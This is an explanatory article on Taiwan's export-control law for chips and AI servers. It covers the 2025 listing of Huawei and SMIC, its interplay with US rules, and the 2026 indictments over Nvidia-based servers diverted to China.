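# Taiwan's export controls on chips and AI servers, and its listing of Huawei and SMIC

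## How Taiwan decides which high-tech exports need a permit

Taiwan requires exporters to get a government permit before they ship strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), which are goods, software and technology with possible military use. The permit system dates from the 1990s and has since become internationally important because Taiwan makes the hardware behind artificial intelligence. According to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, Taiwan makes the vast majority of the world's AI chips. It is also home to many of the companies that build AI servers, computers that hold several AI chips each and that data centres use by the thousand. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

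Both Taiwan and the United States regulate those servers. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act covers any server exported from Taiwan. The United States also applies its export law to them because they contain chips made with American technology, even if the servers never enter the United States. Since 2022 the US has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. Taiwan had no such rule in early December 2026, when its Ministry of Economic Affairs was still "reviewing supporting measures" for wider controls, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* reported.

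### The duty to obtain a permit

Taiwan allows exports by default. Article 11 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) permits restrictions only on certain grounds, including national defence, public security and international agreements. Under Article 13, nobody may export strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) without authorisation. An importer who holds an import permit for SHTC may not transfer the transaction to another importer or redirect the goods to a third country without approval. Traders must also declare the intended use and end user truthfully, and may not change either on their own.

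Under Article 13, the ministry, rather than the Act itself, specifies which goods and countries are covered, and announces them in the government gazette and on its website. The legislature set the duty and the penalties, but the ministry can change which exports they apply to without new legislation. The ministry's International Trade Administration, which the English text of the Act still calls by its former name, the Bureau of Foreign Trade, handles the day-to-day work. It issues the permits and keeps Taiwan's entity list, which names organisations and people to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without government approval.

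### Goods on the lists and goods off them

The ministry's main notice under Article 13 is *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), roughly "categories of strategic high-tech commodities, categories of specific strategic high-tech commodities, and restricted export areas". It refers exporters to five lists of goods. The list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the common military list apply to all destinations. The other three cover goods bound for North Korea, Iran and Russia.

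According to the accounting firm EY's newsletter *安永稅務焦點* (2026), these lists are based on international arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Taiwan has extended the Russian list to Belarus and has banned all trade with North Korea since 2017.

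The ministry can revise the lists fairly quickly. On 17 November 2025, the International Trade Administration opened a 60-day preview of a revision that added 18 items in three categories: advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers (Taipei Times, 2025). AI servers were not among the categories. The new lists took effect less than three months later, on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei*.

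Goods outside the lists can still be SHTC. The notice extends the term to any other export whose end use or end user might serve the production or development of nuclear, biological, chemical, missile or other military weapons. Any one of eight circumstances is enough to establish that possibility. One is that the foreign buyer is on Taiwan's entity list, or that the authorities have warned the exporter about that buyer. The others are red flags: the buyer will not explain what the product is for or has almost no business history; the product does not fit the buyer's trade (EY's example is a small bakery that orders a precision computer); the price or payment terms are odd; the buyer refuses installation and training; the final consignee is a freight forwarder; the packaging or route makes no sense; or anything else about the deal is abnormal.

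This definition reconciles differing accounts of which products need a permit under the entity list. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), which summarizes the agency's own statement, describes a permit requirement for "controlled items", whereas press reports have described one for any product. The two are equivalent as the ministry's notice is worded, because an unlisted product becomes controlled when it is sold to a listed buyer. Read literally, the rule applies even to desk chairs. An entity listing therefore covers far more products than the goods lists do, but only when the buyer is on the entity list.

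### Where China counts as a restricted destination

The same notice names six restricted areas: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, mainland China, Sudan and Syria. For mainland China, though, the restriction covers only twelve kinds of equipment for making semiconductor wafers:

- chemical mechanical polishing machines
- photoresist strippers
- photoresist developers
- photoresist coaters
- rapid thermal processing machines
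- deposition equipment
- cleaning equipment
- dryers
- electron microscopes
- etching machines
- ion implanters
- lithography equipment

All other strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) bound for mainland China fall under the rules for unrestricted areas. The Executive Yuan stated the same limit in January 2026, so the listing of Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in June 2025 had not changed it. Hong Kong does not appear in the notice.

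The narrow entry for China dates from 2012. Until then China, like Iran and North Korea, was a restricted area for SHTC generally, and employees who exported such goods there without a permit risked up to five years in prison. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012), a newspaper report from that May, described a ministry proposal to replace this criminal liability with administrative penalties. PortNews' *Taiwan clears path for high tech exports to China* (2012) reported that the ministry justified loosening the rule on the grounds that the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea had all left China off their own ban lists. Officials kept the penalties for the twelve categories of chipmaking equipment.

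### Applying for a permit and passing customs

The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) set out the procedure. An exporter sends the International Trade Administration an application, the transaction papers and evidence of the end use. The evidence can be a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign importer or end user. The permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can run for two years if the destination belongs to all four multilateral regimes on arms, missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons, or if the exporter already ships regularly to the same importer in an unrestricted area.

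An exporter whose internal compliance programme the agency has recognised can hold a three-year permit covering many countries, buyers and end users, provided its controls are reviewed every year. It also needs no permit to send SHTC to the United States or Japan if it has checked that the foreign trader is not on the entity list. The official English is clumsy here, but an exemption is the only sensible reading. Other exporters get the same exemption for goods worth less than NT$300,000.

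Another shortcut for exports to unrestricted areas lets the exporter replace the usual end-use certificate with other supporting documents if the importer and end user is a government agency, a university or an academic institution. Mainland China counts as unrestricted for most goods, so on its face the shortcut covers sales to Chinese state bodies and universities.

Foreign law affects the procedure only when an exporter wants to re-export SHTC that came from abroad and the country of origin requires its own approval. The exporter must then attach that approval to the Taiwanese application. Taiwan can therefore require an American licence, but only for goods that also need a Taiwanese permit.

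Customs officers make the last check before goods leave Taiwan. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' general export regulations place SHTC on a list of commodities subject to export restriction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management list* describes customs inspections as the means of stopping unauthorised sales to listed entities. Officers can also detain SHTC that pass through Taiwan's ports, bonded warehouses or free trade zones on the way to a restricted area without permission. After shipment, exporters must keep their records for five years, and the authorities can demand documents on where the goods went. Much of this depends on what the exporter declares. An officer can compare the declared buyer with the entity list, but cannot tell from the papers that a buyer in Tokyo intends to resell the goods.

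### Crimes and fines

Whether a breach is a crime depends mostly on the destination. Under Article 27 of the Act, a person commits a crime by doing any of the following:

- shipping SHTC to a restricted region without authorisation
- redirecting SHTC to a restricted region after obtaining an import permit but before the goods reach Taiwan
- changing the declared use or user of imported SHTC to the production or development of weapons

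The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million (about US$92,500). If employees commit the offence in the course of business, the company is also liable to the fine. The agency must also suspend the exporter's trade for one month to one year, or cancel its registration.

An unauthorised shipment of SHTC to any other region falls under Article 27-2, which carries only administrative penalties. The agency may fine the firm between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its trade for between one month and one year, or cancel its registration. A suspension would probably cost a large server maker far more than the fine, although Article 31 lets a suspended firm complete deals it has already made once the agency has verified them. Article 28 sets fines in the same range for exporters who violate the terms of a permit or obtain one by false means. Trade law therefore treats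 lying to get a permit as an administrative offence, though the lie may also break other, criminal laws.

### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls. It has expanded those on advanced computing chips in steps since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send such chips, or servers that contain them, to China and several other groups of countries. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries covered, citing the risk of diversion (sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared). Japan is not covered. BIS separately keeps the US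 Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to ship to. It has no legal connection with Taiwan's list.

These controls reach a factory in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies American export regulations to an item made abroad if the item is the "direct product" of specified technology or software. It also applies them if the plant that made the item, or a major component of that plant, is such a direct product. The second condition can cover a chip factory that relies on American machinery.

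The exporter must determine separately whether an item that meets the test needs a licence, based on its classification, destination, end use and end user. The rule has several versions. BIS originally designed the one for companies on the US Entity List with Huawei in mind, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Another version covers advanced computing items, and Morrison Foerster notes that it applies whatever the destination.

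### One server, three buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips and asks neither government for permission.

| Buyer | Taiwanese permit | Taiwanese penalty for the export itself | US licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in China | Required | Fine, suspension or deregistration | Required |
| Unlisted company in China | Not required, unless a red flag appears | None, unless a red flag appears; then as for Huawei | Required |
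| Company in Japan that resells to China | Not required, unless a red flag appears | None, unless a red flag appears; then as for Huawei | Required for the resale to China |

Huawei is on Taiwan's entity list, so the server becomes SHTC whether or not it appears on a goods list, and the seller needs a permit. Because a server is not one of the twelve kinds of chipmaking equipment, mainland China counts as an unrestricted area for this sale, so the seller faces only the administrative penalties of Article 27-2. This fits Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times that a control on sales to all customers in China would let Taiwan prosecute AI chip smuggling to China as a criminal violation "for the first time". Under US rules, the seller needs a licence both because of the destination and because Huawei is on the US Entity List.

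A seller who supplies the unlisted Chinese company has broken American rules but, if the deal shows no red flags, has not broken Taiwan's export law. Taiwanese officials warn such sellers that they may be violating US rules, but a Taiwanese court cannot punish anyone for ignoring the warning. Stan (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* that the ministry had held 18 sessions in 2026 to remind businesses of Taiwanese and foreign export rules.

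The Japanese route is harder to detect. The sale needs no American licence if the server stays with an ordinary Japanese user, but reselling it abroad does, because American controls still apply when the server is re-exported. A Taiwanese seller who knew of the plan at the time of the sale also risks liability. Japan's own export law applies to the resale too. In Taiwan, the sale to Japan looks ordinary because the destination is unrestricted and the buyer is on no list. A red flag, such as a freight forwarder named as the final consignee, would make the server SHTC. Even then, shipping it without a permit would bring only administrative penalties, since neither Japan nor (for servers) mainland China is restricted. An exporter with a recognised compliance programme might not need a permit for Japan.

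So an unauthorised sale of AI chips to an unlisted Chinese buyer broke US rules but was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors had to find another offence in how the seller carried it out. In the first known detentions, in May 2026, they relied on falsified documents.

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported in October 2026 that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled goods, after which smugglers would face charges under the Foreign Trade Act. Under the current rules, adding them to that list would not be enough for those charges. Exporters would need a permit to sell them to any buyer in China, but Article 27-2 would still apply to violations as long as the entry for mainland China covers only twelve kinds of chipmaking equipment. For the prison terms in Article 27 to apply, the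 ministry would also have to widen that entry, which it can do by notice.

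## The listing of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) to its entity list. Huawei makes phones, network equipment and AI processors. SMIC is China's largest chipmaker and Huawei's partner in advanced chips. The agency put the new list on its website without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, and confirmed the change on 15 June, after the press had noticed.

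The two companies and their subsidiaries were a small part of the update. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) reported that the agency had added 601 entities from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and mainland China, bringing the list to 10,844 entities and individuals. The list also includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Taiwan had not previously listed any of China's leading technology companies or chipmakers.

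Taiwan also listed several subsidiaries under their own names. Bloomberg identified Huawei units in Japan, Russia and Germany, and mentioned SMIC subsidiaries without naming them. The overseas entries matter because a sale to an ordinary buyer in Japan or Germany might not need a permit.

The agency gave the same reason for listing all 601 names, which AFP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export blacklist* (2025) quotes as "the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations". It bases its list mainly on the sanctions and control lists of the United Nations Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). China has a veto on the Security Council, so the agency almost certainly followed the US Entity List when it added Huawei and SMIC.

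### Why Taiwan acted years after the United States

The United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. For chips, Taiwan had little need to follow at once, because American law already applied to its factories. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its controls to certain foreign-made items when the seller knows they are going to a company marked "footnote 1" on the list. It gave that mark to Huawei and its listed affiliates outside the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

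American rules restricted the companies that build and supply chip plants less. Some of their supplies, such as building materials or basic chemicals, may fall outside the foreign direct product rule. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build infrastructure for a little-known network of chip plants across southern China. Taiwanese authorities then investigated four local firms over the allegations, according to NTD's *Taiwan Blacklists China’s Huawei, SMIC Amid Escalating US–China Semiconductor Race* (2025).

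In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910B and found a TSMC chip inside. The 910B was then regarded as the most advanced AI processor mass-produced by a Chinese company. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose chip matched the one in the 910B. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying more kinds of chips to Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral.

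BIS adopted the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025 in response to this diversion. The rule requires additional checks on advanced computing chips, so it directly affects foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In August 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pressed BIS to clarify that the rule was still in force (Yee, 2026, *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*). TSMC also faced a possible US penalty of $1 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in The Express Tribune's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to blacklist in move targeting China* (2025).

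*Taiwan SHTC Entity List Explained* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, treats the Sophgo affair as the trigger for the listing. The timing makes that plausible, but the listing would have been a poor remedy. TSMC's named customer was Sophgo, and a permit requirement for sales to Huawei doesn't stop a sale when the seller doesn't know that Huawei is behind the order. American law had already barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, and the chips still reached it.

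Pressure from Washington and Taiwan's wish to show that it was a reliable partner probably mattered at least as much. In May 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. That same month Taiwan told BIS that it would "extend" its semiconductor controls and "prevent the outflow of national critical technologies", as Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List* reported. The listing came a few weeks later. Relations with Beijing had also worsened that year, after President William Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" for the first time.

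### What the listing added to the American controls

The listing changed little in practice for advanced chips. Huawei could not lawfully buy them from TSMC before June 2025, and TSMC had stopped supplying the company almost five years earlier. The listing did give Taiwan the power to stop and penalise such a sale under its own law.

The change was also small for the twelve kinds of wafer-making equipment, which already needed a permit for any buyer in mainland China. Hamamoto warns exporters of a "realistic criminal risk" for unlicensed shipments to Huawei or SMIC in mainland China generally, but under the ministry's notice that risk applies mainly to this equipment.

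The listing had the most effect on goods that American rules did not cover. Before it, a Taiwanese manufacturer could supply a Huawei chip plant with chemicals, pipes or machinery containing no American technology without asking the Taiwanese or American government, as long as the goods were on no control list and the deal raised no red flags. Since June 2025 it has needed a Taiwanese permit. Bloomberg expected the restrictions to at least partly cut off Huawei and SMIC from Taiwan's plant construction technologies, materials and equipment.

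Taiwanese customs officers can now also hold back goods bound for either company before shipment. BIS can punish a company after a violation and cut it off from American suppliers, but it has no officers inspecting cargo at Taiwanese ports.

It is less clear how far the listing applies to construction work. A Taiwanese contractor that sends drawings or specialised equipment to a Huawei site is making an export covered by the rules. A contractor may not be doing so if it sends only managers and buys its materials in China, unless those managers pass on technology that counts as an export.

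Early assessments suggested a small immediate effect. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) summarised reporting by Taiwan's Economic Daily News, which found little reaction among local technology firms. Most declined to comment and noted they had already distanced themselves from Huawei or halted shipments after the US listing. The newspaper suggested that Taiwanese makers of phones and network equipment could gain from Huawei's troubles. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst in Washington, told reporters that the listing was "more of an effort to further tighten the screws" on American-led controls and might not cause immediate disruption.

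These forecasts were made in the first days after the news. Suppliers still working for Huawei or SMIC would have been the most affected, but they also had the most reason to play down their ties. The number of permits the agency has granted or refused would be a better measure of the listing's effect. The agency's June 2026 release on the entity list gives the number of names added and removed but no figures on permits.

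The listing's effect would be harder to judge from chip output. Huawei and SMIC had produced a 7-nanometre chip for the Mate 60 phone in 2023, after years on the US Entity List. Just before Taiwan acted, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, as saying that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones. Any later change in that gap would reflect American controls, Chinese state investment and the companies' own engineering as well as Taiwan's permit rule. Delays or substitutions at plants that had relied on Taiwanese contractors and materials would be the clearest sign that Taiwan's rule had a separate effect.

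### Permits, affiliates and middlemen

The listing requires exporters to obtain a permit before selling to Huawei or SMIC, and the agency may approve a sale. The Express Tribune described it as prohibiting the two companies from buying key chip technologies and services from Taiwanese companies. US rules are often stricter as written, because BIS reviews many applications for companies on the US Entity List under a presumption of denial. Taiwan's June 2026 release mentions the permit requirement but no comparable presumption. Taiwan could therefore refuse every application for Huawei or approve some of them without changing the list.

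A second limit is that Huawei's ownership of a subsidiary does not by itself make the subsidiary subject to the permit requirement. Huawei's Japanese unit, for example, needed its own entry on the list. A new shell company might still raise one of the ministry's red flags, but an established affiliate or distributor placing an ordinary order could raise none.

The United States tried to solve the same problem in September 2025, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. According to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, this added controls on an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. The Commerce Department suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that October. Hamamoto's company reported that in September 2026 the two governments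 announced an extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027.

An ownership rule would cover subsidiaries but not a company like Sophgo, if Huawei held no stake in it. In June 2026, according to the Taipei Times, Taiwanese authorities were considering requiring permits for all AI chip sales to China. Officials would not need to identify Huawei as the buyer to apply that rule, but a buyer could still order through a third country.

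### Beijing's response and Taipei's case

On 17 June 2025, China's Foreign Ministry objected to the listing. Export Compliance Daily's *Beijing Criticizes Taiwan's Decision to Add Huawei, SMIC to Entity List* (2025) reported that a spokesperson accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls, and said that Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party was "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the U.S." The Chinese embassy in Washington called relations between Taiwan and Chinese companies an internal affair, in keeping with Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China.

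On 9 July China's Ministry of Commerce added eight Taiwanese organisations to its own export control list and prohibited exports of dual-use items to them. They included the Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology and several shipbuilders, according to Thomson Reuters' *China adds eight Taiwan companies to export control list* (2025). The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, much the same grounds Taiwan had given a month earlier. The listing may have been retaliation, given its timing, but the ministry did not present it that way, and it targeted suppliers to Taiwan's defence and shipbuilding industries rather than chip companies.

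Taiwan's government presented the listing as a routine update under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, following a regular review by several agencies. It also had its own grievances against the Chinese chip industry, and had repeatedly promised to crack down on what it described as attempts by Chinese companies, including SMIC, to steal technology and lure away Taiwanese engineers. In its May 2025 comments to BIS, it had referred to protecting supply chains from "non-market behaviors".

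The two governments' accounts conflict less than they appear to. Taiwan used its own law and had long had its own reasons to keep chip technology from SMIC, but it acted only when Washington was asking its partners to do more.

### Changes to the list since June 2025

The agency added another 279 entities in September 2025, including some from Pakistan, Iran and China, according to Taiwan News. It added 213 more that December. On 1 April 2026 it added 65 and removed eight, according to Global Trade Alert.

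A larger revision followed on 9 June 2026, when the agency added 265 entities and removed 13. The list then held more than 11,480 entities and individuals, according to the agency's release *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體* (2026), which Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) distributed. The added entities came from Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, mainland China and the United Arab Emirates, among other places.

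Most of the known targets had little to do with China's chip industry. A report in Taiwan's Liberty Times, *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡* (林, 2026), described companies in Iran's drone and aerospace supply chains, North Korean financial and technology bodies under US sanctions, and transit networks in China and Hong Kong. Listing the transit networks shows that the agency is willing to target middlemen as well as final users. But it has to identify them first, and smugglers can set up new companies before an interagency committee can meet to list them.

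Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reported that a Taiwan-based researcher proposed in August 2026 that Taiwan review the entities the United States had listed before 2022, whose names are already public. The review would close gaps in Taiwan's own controls without automatically adopting every American designation. Huawei and SMIC were among those entities, and Taiwan did not list them until June 2025.

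Automatic adoption would have avoided that delay, but it would also make the Taiwanese list depend on US negotiations with China. After the Busan meeting, the Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China, and Koren and Spicher found that additions to the US Entity List had slowed to their lowest rate since 2008. If Taiwan only copied new American entries, it would also add Chinese companies more slowly.

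## Prosecutions over Nvidia servers sent to China

Taiwan's first known detentions over AI chip smuggling concerned servers that the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) had built with Nvidia chips. On 20 May 2026, officers directed by prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, searched 12 locations and seized pallets of the servers. The prosecutors then sought to detain three men on suspicion of forging documents to get such servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). Taiwan News gave their surnames as Yu, Wang and Chen.

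The men allegedly put a false product name on the export declaration and listed a country in Northeast Asia as the destination. Prosecutors said more than ten servers, worth about NT$10 million (US$312,500) each, had already reached Hong Kong through a third location, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Prosecutors did not yet know whether the servers had gone on to mainland China.

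Prosecutors carried out a second round of searches on 29 June. 王 (2026), in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*, reported that they searched Supermicro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in Taiwan, its distributor Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom, which rents out data centre space. Supermicro (2026) denied on its website that any authority had raided its offices, but confirmed that investigators had detained four of its employees for questioning. According to The Next Web's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (2026), the court ordered two of them, managers surnamed Lin and Wang, into custody along with an Albatron executive, while two Chief Telecom employees got bail. The Manila Times (2026) reported that by 2 July Keelung's head prosecutor, Huang Sheng, counted nine people under investigation and six in custody, and that the number of servers allegedly shipped had risen to about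 50.

In late July, a senior manager surnamed Chang at Nvidia's Taiwan office became the seventh person in custody. Chang dealt with the company's sales partners. The Keelung District Prosecutors' Office announced its indictments on 24 August.

### Eight defendants or nine

News reports gave the number of people charged as either eight or nine. According to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2026), prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery over the servers, and a ninth in a related case about money taken from the distributor Albatron. The ninth, a man surnamed Ho, runs a company called Quintai Electronics.

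Neither number includes the man who, according to prosecutors, really ran Flying Tiger Technology, the company that bought the servers. He is surnamed Chen, like the company's president, and was still at large when prosecutors indicted the others. The defendants' positions in the table come from Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), and the sentences that prosecutors requested come from *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*, a report by 葉 (2026) for the news site ETtoday.

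| Defendant | Position | Sentence sought over the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | 5 years |
| Lin | Sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan branch | 5 years |
| Wang | Sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan branch | 5 years |
| Wang | Head of the trading company Long Wins | 5 years |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger | 3 years |
| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom | 3 years |
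| Yu | Head of the customs broker Chance See International | 18 months |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron | Leniency, because he confessed and cooperated |

### How the servers allegedly reached China

Prosecutors allege that the scheme began in February 2025, when the two Chens set out to resell AI servers at a profit. According to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, a Central News Agency report by 王 (2026), they took control of a company in Japan that could serve as an intermediary between Taiwan and the real buyers, and got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list of approved customers. By July they had a customer and a plan for the exports.

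Flying Tiger then ordered 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. It stated in its papers that it would install all of them in space rented from Chief Telecom in Taiwan.

The company first received two servers. When the original buyer could not pay, Albatron's Lu allegedly found a Chinese one. The head of Long Wins, who had heard about the servers from Supermicro's Wang, brought in another Chinese buyer for the next 64. Prosecutors say this Wang hinted to his colleague Lin that he knew where the servers were going, and that Lin agreed to give him a share of the proceeds to keep the matter quiet.

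Those 66 servers all reached China, 50 through Indonesia and 16 directly. Eight more, from a final delivery of 64, went through Japan and then Hong Kong to the mainland, bringing the total that reached China to 74. Exporters had declared that the other 56 were going to a company in Japan, but customs officers noticed irregularities and held them in Taiwan.

葉 adds that customs demanded an SHTC export permit, so the officers probably treated the irregularities as a red flag. If so, Taiwan's permit system stopped nearly half the order, even though prosecutors could not base their charges on it.

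Prosecutors estimate that the resales brought in US$21.2 million, or about US$287,000 a server. It is unclear how much of this was profit. Focus Taiwan calls the sum "illicit proceeds", while the Chinese-language reports describe it as illicit gains. The 74 servers would have been worth about US$23 million at the NT$10 million each that prosecutors gave in May. The estimate could therefore be close to the total the sellers received, or it could be their profit, which would mean they nearly doubled their money. Investigators seized about US$457,000 and NT$39 million, together less than a tenth of the estimate, and part of that may relate to the Albatron money.

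### The checks that should have stopped the sale

Nvidia and Supermicro both prohibited buyers from reselling the servers. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's approved list and document who would use the servers and for what, and the two companies verified the documents. For larger orders, sales staff and technicians also had to visit the site where the servers would go. Focus Taiwan and other English-language reports put the threshold at more than eight servers, while 王's Chinese wording would ordinarily include an order of exactly eight. An order for 130 servers required a visit under either threshold.

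A proper visit should have ended the deal, because Chief Telecom's site had too little electrical power and bandwidth for 130 servers. Prosecutors say the defendants knew this and hid it. Chang emailed his superiors at Nvidia that the verification was complete and asked them to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to sell. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of concealing that Flying Tiger could not afford the servers and that the money came from a Chinese company.

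Some defendants allegedly supported the story with fake websites and false export documents. The two Chens gave Supermicro's Taiwan branch another false statement to obtain the 64 servers in the second delivery.

If the account is right, the rules were reasonable but depended on the honesty of employees who stood to gain from the sale. 葉 reports that Supermicro staff appear to have earned performance bonuses from the order. An inspector from outside the sales department, with no stake in the order, would have been harder to recruit into the scheme. The sellers also seem to have checked the site mainly before delivery. If someone had gone back to count the first 66 servers before releasing the last 64, the empty racks might have exposed the scheme.

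### Breach of trust, forgery and the missing export offence

Prosecutors had to build the case on general criminal law because Taiwan's trade law did not make the export itself a crime. Breach of trust, under Article 342 of the Criminal Code, is an offence against an employer or client. The prosecution must prove four things:

- the defendant was handling someone else's affairs
- the defendant acted against that duty
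- the defendant intended to gain unlawfully or to harm the person served
- the act damaged that person's property or other interests

The charge best fits Chang, Lin and Supermicro's Wang, who worked for the companies deceived by the false papers and so owed them a duty. The customs broker and the head of the trading company owed Nvidia and Supermicro no such duty. The case against those two presumably relies on the code's rule that someone who joins in an offence can be liable without holding the position it requires.

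Damage may be the hardest element to prove. Nvidia and Supermicro sold their products, and there is no suggestion that Flying Tiger failed to pay. The prosecutors' statement accuses the defendants of "increasing corporate compliance costs" and harming Taiwan's image abroad. Higher compliance costs harm the companies, so prosecutors may intend to use them to prove damage. Harm to Taiwan's image would not help prove this element, because the state is not the employer.

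A forgery charge requires a document, and the obvious candidates are the end-user statements and export papers. The Criminal Code covers documents made in another's name without authority and, for people acting in the course of business, entries they know to be false. In both cases, the document must be capable of harming the public or another person. The dispute is likely to be over what the defendants knew, because an employee who passed on a false statement in good faith would not be guilty of forging it.

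An export offence would be simpler to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that the defendants knowingly sent controlled goods to a restricted destination without a permit, but not that they had deceived anyone at Nvidia. Under the existing charges, a seller who honestly declared that a server was going to an unlisted company in China would not have committed forgery, and if the seller's management had approved the deal, no employee would have betrayed the company. Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, said the charges available in Taiwan could be "a harder bar to meet" that narrows the range of cases prosecutors can pursue.

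Penalties are also fairly low. The five years sought for four of the defendants is the statutory maximum, according to 王. By comparison, a Taiwanese court in April 2026 sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years for stealing data from TSMC.

Ho allegedly issued four invoices for services that nobody had provided, and Albatron paid about NT$39.2 million on them. Prosecutors say Ho, Lin and Lu shared some NT$22 million of it. All three face a charge of aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. Prosecutors want Lin to serve six years for this charge alone, the longest sentence they requested. They asked for leniency for Lu and for Ho, who confessed.

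### The companies' responses and the state of the case

Prosecutors charged individuals but not Nvidia or Supermicro. Nvidia spokesperson Patrick Rutherford said the company would work with the authorities to help resolve the allegations quickly, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Supermicro attributed the arrests of its two former employees to its cooperation with investigators. In July, it had said it was not a target of the investigation and had been supplying information for several months.

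*輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that Supermicro dismissed the employees involved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier publicly criticised Supermicro's compliance programme. The indictment makes that criticism awkward, since prosecutors call Nvidia's own manager the "key figure" in releasing the chips. They also say he showed a poor attitude after the offence, played down his role and tried to shift responsibility.

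In November foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help with the case. The prosecutors' office said it knew nothing about this, according to 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員*. No verdict had been reported by 8 December, when EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* described the charges as still subject to court review.

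### A larger American case, and the question of scale

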